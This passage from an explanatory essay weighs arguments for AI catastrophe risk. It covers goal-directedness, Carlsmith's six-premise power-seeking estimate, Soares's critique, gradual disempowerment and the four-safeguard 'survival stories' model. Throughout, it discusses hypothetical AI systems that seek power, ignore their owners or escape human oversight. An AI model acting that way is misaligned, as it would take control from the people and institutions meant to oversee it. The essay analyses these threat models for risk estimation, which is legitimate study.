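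This version needs only one strongly goal-directed system, which makes the agency premise easier to support. But it makes the conditional premise harder to support, because that premise now has to hold even when the system faces many others. Limited agents can still be useful guards. A bank could have one agent check today's transfers for fraud and another look for break-ins, and neither would need a goal that lasts beyond the day. Whether such guards would be enough depends on how much more capable the strongly goal-directed system is and how early anyone notices it.

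### From weak to strong

The most direct way to connect the two premises is to show that weakly goal-directed systems become strongly goal-directed. Coherence arguments are better suited to showing this than to showing that intelligent systems have goals in the first place. In a discussion with Grace, Shah agreed that these arguments help explain how a system could make that change.

However, a system that tries to remove its inconsistencies may not succeed. Grace gives the example of a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and tries to fix this by valuing them the same as pears. But its preferences still run in a circle through apples, bananas and pears. She guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but isn't sure.

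Successful repairs would make the bakery's agent buy more consistently, but it would still have a list, a budget and a deadline. Coherence arguments therefore support one row of the table, which the agency arguments already support fairly well.

One respondent to Grace accepts that the first advanced systems might be pseudo-agents, but expects dangerous ones to arise when systems repeatedly redesign themselves. A system would stop redesigning itself only when it could find nothing more to improve, and by then it would look coherent to itself and to us. The respondent also warns that systems with short-term aims would be unstable, since any long-term aims they picked up could grow with each redesign.

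This supplies a linking premise for systems that do rewrite themselves, but assumes that they will have a reason to. The bakery's first agent might see that a smarter version of itself could get better prices next year, but it doesn't care about next year, so it has no reason to spend this week building that version. An agent that cared about next year's prices would have a reason, but it would already have one of the features the redesign was supposed to explain. The link is stronger if developers ask AI systems to design their successors, because then the systems don't need a lasting aim to begin. But the successors' goals would depend partly on what the developers asked for. The reply to Grace accepts that if many pseudo-agents gradually built the next generation, buyers' demand for trust and reliability might favour less agency.

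Competition could also push owners to remove limits on their agents. Suppose flour costs 1 dollar a kilo after the harvest and 1.30 dollars in spring, and the bakery uses 500 kilos a week. Buying 26 weeks' supply, or 13,000 kilos, at the lower price would save 3,900 dollars, or 2,900 after paying 1,000 for storage. The bakery's agent can't spend 13,000 dollars at once because its budget is 2,000 dollars a week, so a rival with a yearly budget can undercut the bakery. The owner then has a good reason to give her agent a longer horizon and more money.

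That is evidence for part of the link, because it explains why someone who wants only cheap flour would choose an agent with more of the dangerous features. But the new agent still has a budget, and the owner can still cancel its orders. To complete the link, competition would have to favor agents that ignore their owners as well as agents that plan further ahead. That could happen if owners who stopped to check every decision lost too much business, but the flour example doesn't show that it would.

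In the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, one commenter argues that strongly goal-oriented AI could earn a lot of money by running companies or trading shares, so someone who cares little about safety will probably build a "CEO-bot", whatever safety researchers prefer. The post's author replies that market incentives aren't the only influence, because the people who run companies also care about status, reputation and one another. We often direct people and institutions with vague mission statements, social norms, and checks and balances rather than a single precise objective. A company could direct its AI chief executive in a similar way. The argument from competition still has to establish whether the company would keep those checks once a competitor had dropped them.

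## Putting probabilities on the two premises

AI could be worth worrying about even if neither premise is certain. Someone who gives the agency premise a probability of 50%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that goal-directed AI would lead to catastrophe, should put the chance of catastrophe from goal-directed AI at 10%. Her total estimate also has to include the chance of a catastrophe that doesn't involve goal-directed AI.

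Let G again stand for the claim that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed. Earlier, D stood for the claim that catastrophe is likely. Here it has to stand for the catastrophe itself, since its probability is what we want to know. The halves of the argument then combine like this:

P(D) = P(G) × P(D | G) + P(not G) × P(D | not G).

P(D | G) is the probability of catastrophe if G is true. If a reader puts this at 20%, the probability of G at 50%, and the risk without goal-directed AI at 2%, her total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11%. The two-premise argument covers only the first term, so a sceptic who persuades her that G is certainly false still leaves her with a 2% risk.

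### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. In 2021 he gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategically aware planners that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
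| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

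Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit the premises. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises roughly correspond to the agency premise, though strong incentives to build something don't guarantee that anyone will. Their product is 52%. The other four correspond to the conditional premise, and their product is about 10%. Raising the second premise to 100% because of the market for agents would increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Raising the first to 100% as well would bring it to 9.9%. Carlsmith's definition of a planner doesn't require lasting aims, so most of his doubt is about the later premises, which concern whether planners will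 seek power and whether people will stop them.

He also estimated only part of P(D), because his product leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI systems give the wrong people power.

### Weak and strong goal-directedness in numbers

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so a single yes-or-no G is too crude. The next table sorts possible futures by the most goal-directed advanced systems that people build. The figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

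| Goal-directedness | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Weak | 75% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Strong | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The total is about 7.5%. Suppose a writer uses "goal-directed" in both the weak and the strong sense without noticing. She finds good evidence that AI systems will be at least weakly goal-directed, and multiplies the 95% probability of this by the 30% risk from strongly goal-directed systems. Her answer is 28.5%, nearly four times too high. She should multiply the 95% by the average risk across the weak and strong futures, weighted by their probabilities, which is about 7.9%. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the 20% chance of strong goal-directedness by the 2% risk from the weak kind, which gives 0.4%.

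With the same figures, evidence that moved 20 percentage points from the second row to the third would raise the total from 7.5% to about 13%. Proof that all advanced systems will at least pursue their tasks would matter much less, because it would move the 5% in the first row to the second and raise the total only to 7.6%.

Three rows are still a simplification. With a finer scale, the calculation becomes

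P(D) = Σ P(*g*) × P(D | *g*), summed over all levels *g* of goal-directedness.

Nobody has measured how the risk changes from one level to the next, so adding rows would make the calculation look more precise without making it more reliable.

### Why the premises can't be estimated separately

People's beliefs about P(D | G) can change P(G). If governments and companies come to think that goal-directed AI would probably be disastrous, they may build less of it, and a forecast of disaster could then prove false because people believed it. Grace's point about cautious buyers is one example. Carlsmith likewise expects the threat of regulation, lawsuits and public anger to make companies less keen to deploy systems they are unsure about. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more general point that people respond to a situation as they interpret it, even if they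 are wrong.

Suppose there is an even chance that goal-directed AI will look dangerous. If it looks dangerous, there is a 10% chance that people build it, and a 40% risk of catastrophe if they do. If it looks safe, there is an 80% chance that they build it, and a 10% risk if they do. An analyst who estimates the premises separately might average the two cases to get a 45% chance that people build it and a 25% risk if they do, then multiply these to get about 11%. But the overall risk is 10% × 40% = 4% if AI looks dangerous and 80% × 10% = 8% if it looks safe, so the right answer is the average of these, 6%.

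The connection can also run the other way. Suppose instead there is an even chance that companies are racing each other. In a race, they build goal-directed AI with a probability of 80% and take so little care that the risk from it is 40%. Without a race, both figures are 10%. The averages are still 45% and 25%, but the right answer is now 16.5%.

The formula works in both examples, provided that P(D | G) is the risk in the futures where people build the systems. That risk is about 13% in the first example and 37% in the second. To estimate it, we have to ask why people built the systems despite the warnings. They may have solved the safety problem, failed to see it, or felt that they had no choice.

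Someone deciding what to do about AI will find the risk under each policy more useful than one overall probability. An official considering a ban shouldn't treat the danger as small just because she expects to impose it.

### Whether long arguments make the risk look too small

Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, objected that people who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the product. At 50% per premise, six premises give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the method more than the facts.

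One difficulty in assigning these probabilities is that it's hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. Suppose all six premises have the same unknown probability, and we consider every value equally likely. The first premise gets 50%. Learning that it's true makes high values more plausible, so the second gets 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 6/7 for the sixth. The product is 1/7, or about 14%, which is about nine times the figure we get from using 50% throughout. Carlsmith's premises are less closely connected than this, but anyone who forgets to update after each step will still tend to get too low a figure.

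Soares also complained that catastrophe can happen in several ways, while a single chain of premises describes only one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold, with a later one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Soares suggested reversing the exercise by listing everything that has to go right. If survival needs three things with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

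Carlsmith warns about both problems in his report and calls the product a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also gave a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again comes to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent.

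He replied to Soares that some predictions do need many things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities is right for those. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. An argument should be divided into premises where the real uncertainties are. If one factor, such as how competently governments handle emergencies, affects several premises, it should be its own premise. He also doubted that survival strictly needs all three things on Soares's list, and any chance of surviving without one of them raises the total probability of survival.

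Judging by Soares's own figures, the number of premises explains only a small part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. He got about 77% with the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% with the six-premise version, a difference of eight percentage points. He and Carlsmith differ by more than sixty points on either version. They mostly disagree about factual questions, such as how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would learn from a trillion-dollar accident.

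A two-premise argument is less exposed to Soares's objection, but it can hide how much has to happen. P(D | G) covers every step from the first bad goal to the loss of control, and a reader who gives it 50% because it is a single premise may not have thought about those steps.

### Catastrophe without goal-directed AI

The second term in the formula, P(not G) × P(D | not G), covers misuse, such as a terrorist using an obedient system to design a pathogen. It can also cover a slower route in which no AI system tries to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work and thought. About 60% of US national income pays for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because many other people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because she earns money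 from her own work.

If AI does most people's work more cheaply, they lose their wages and therefore much of their influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Rich companies can shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. A firm that keeps people in charge out of principle loses business to rivals that don't. In the extreme case, people can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

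Many of the systems in this story would be agents that run factories or choose investments, so they would be weakly goal-directed. The whole story belongs to the second term if G means strong goal-directedness, but much of it moves to the first if G means the weak kind. Under either definition, showing that AI systems will stop when their tasks are done would not refute the story.

The earlier table gave very low risks, 0.1% and 2%, to futures without strongly goal-directed systems. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues might raise both figures to 5%, which would bring her overall risk estimate to 10%. If she then learned that nobody would ever build a strongly goal-directed system, her estimate would still be 5%.

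Jedlička doubts that people would give up their influence so quietly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers have already gone on strike over AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but answer that each institution people could use to resist, such as the state, would be under pressure from the others.

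Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but weaker reasons to expect it to succeed. He grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he expects the approach of advanced AI to cause serious conflict. His argument gives us reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that P(D | not G) is negligible.

These routes have different causes, so one overall guess at the second term isn't very informative, and a safeguard against one route may do nothing about another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates misaligned autonomous systems, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competitive deployment, and warns against collapsing them into a "universal risk equation". The formula here only adds up probabilities and doesn't explain how any of the routes work.

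Some published formulas omit the second term. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment, but both require an AI takeover, and it counts every future without a takeover as benign. Its total therefore excludes the risk from a pathogen made with the help of an obedient AI system.

### An argument from power

An argument about AI risk can also do without an agency premise. The argument in *AI Survival Stories* predicts disaster from the power of AI systems, not from their goals. Cappelen and colleagues test it by describing four ways in which people might survive the next few thousand years:

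- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy us.
- Oversight: people detect and disable the systems that do.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% figures unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They point out that even if someone is 80% sure of a plateau, alignment or oversight would need a 75% chance of saving humanity without one to bring the risk down to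 5%.

Cappelen and colleagues place doubts about agency under alignment. They count AI without goals as a form of "indifference", one of the ways a powerful system might leave us alone. A sceptic who thinks AI systems will have no goals could raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, which would cut the total from 6.25% to 1.25%. This avoids the circularity charge, because nobody has to assume that powerful systems have goals. But one number then has to cover both whether AI systems will have goals and whether those goals will be harmless.

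Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, thinks Cappelen and colleagues make alignment look harder than they have shown it to be. He points out that countries also have conflicting goals but don't usually destroy one another. Like Thorstad, he argues that a system can want some power without seeking enough of it to destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues replied that peace between countries depends partly on each being able to hurt the other, and that people may not be able to hurt a much more powerful AI. They also said they had never claimed the chance of alignment was extremely low. Their overall estimate doesn't depend on that claim, since a 50% chance of alignment is compatible with a substantial risk.

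Other commentators questioned the structure of the model. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that if we have no idea how reliable the safeguards are, the risk is higher than it first seems because the safeguards are related. The updating rule used above for six premises shows how this can happen. For four safeguards, it gives a 20% chance that all of them fail, compared with 6.25% if each independently has a 50% chance of failing.

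Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the method tends to overestimate the risk because it can overlook ways of surviving. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the aligned ones hold the others in check. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth survival story. If it had a 50% chance of success, it would halve their 6.25% risk estimate. They also agreed that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubted that they had missed much. They argued that if you know the usual reasons why a friend might skip a party, you can estimate fairly well how likely he is to come.

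This works only if the listed safeguards keep people safe. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a technical plateau might not. She compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which many connected banks gradually become fragile and a shock then sets off the collapse. This can happen even if no single bank is strong enough to bring down the economy. AI systems of limited ability could weaken institutions in the same way. Cappelen and colleagues answered that if such systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, they would count as powerful enough, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to achieve. Anyone estimating its probability has to consider what ordinary AI systems might do to society over centuries, as well as whether scientists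 will run out of ways to make them more capable.
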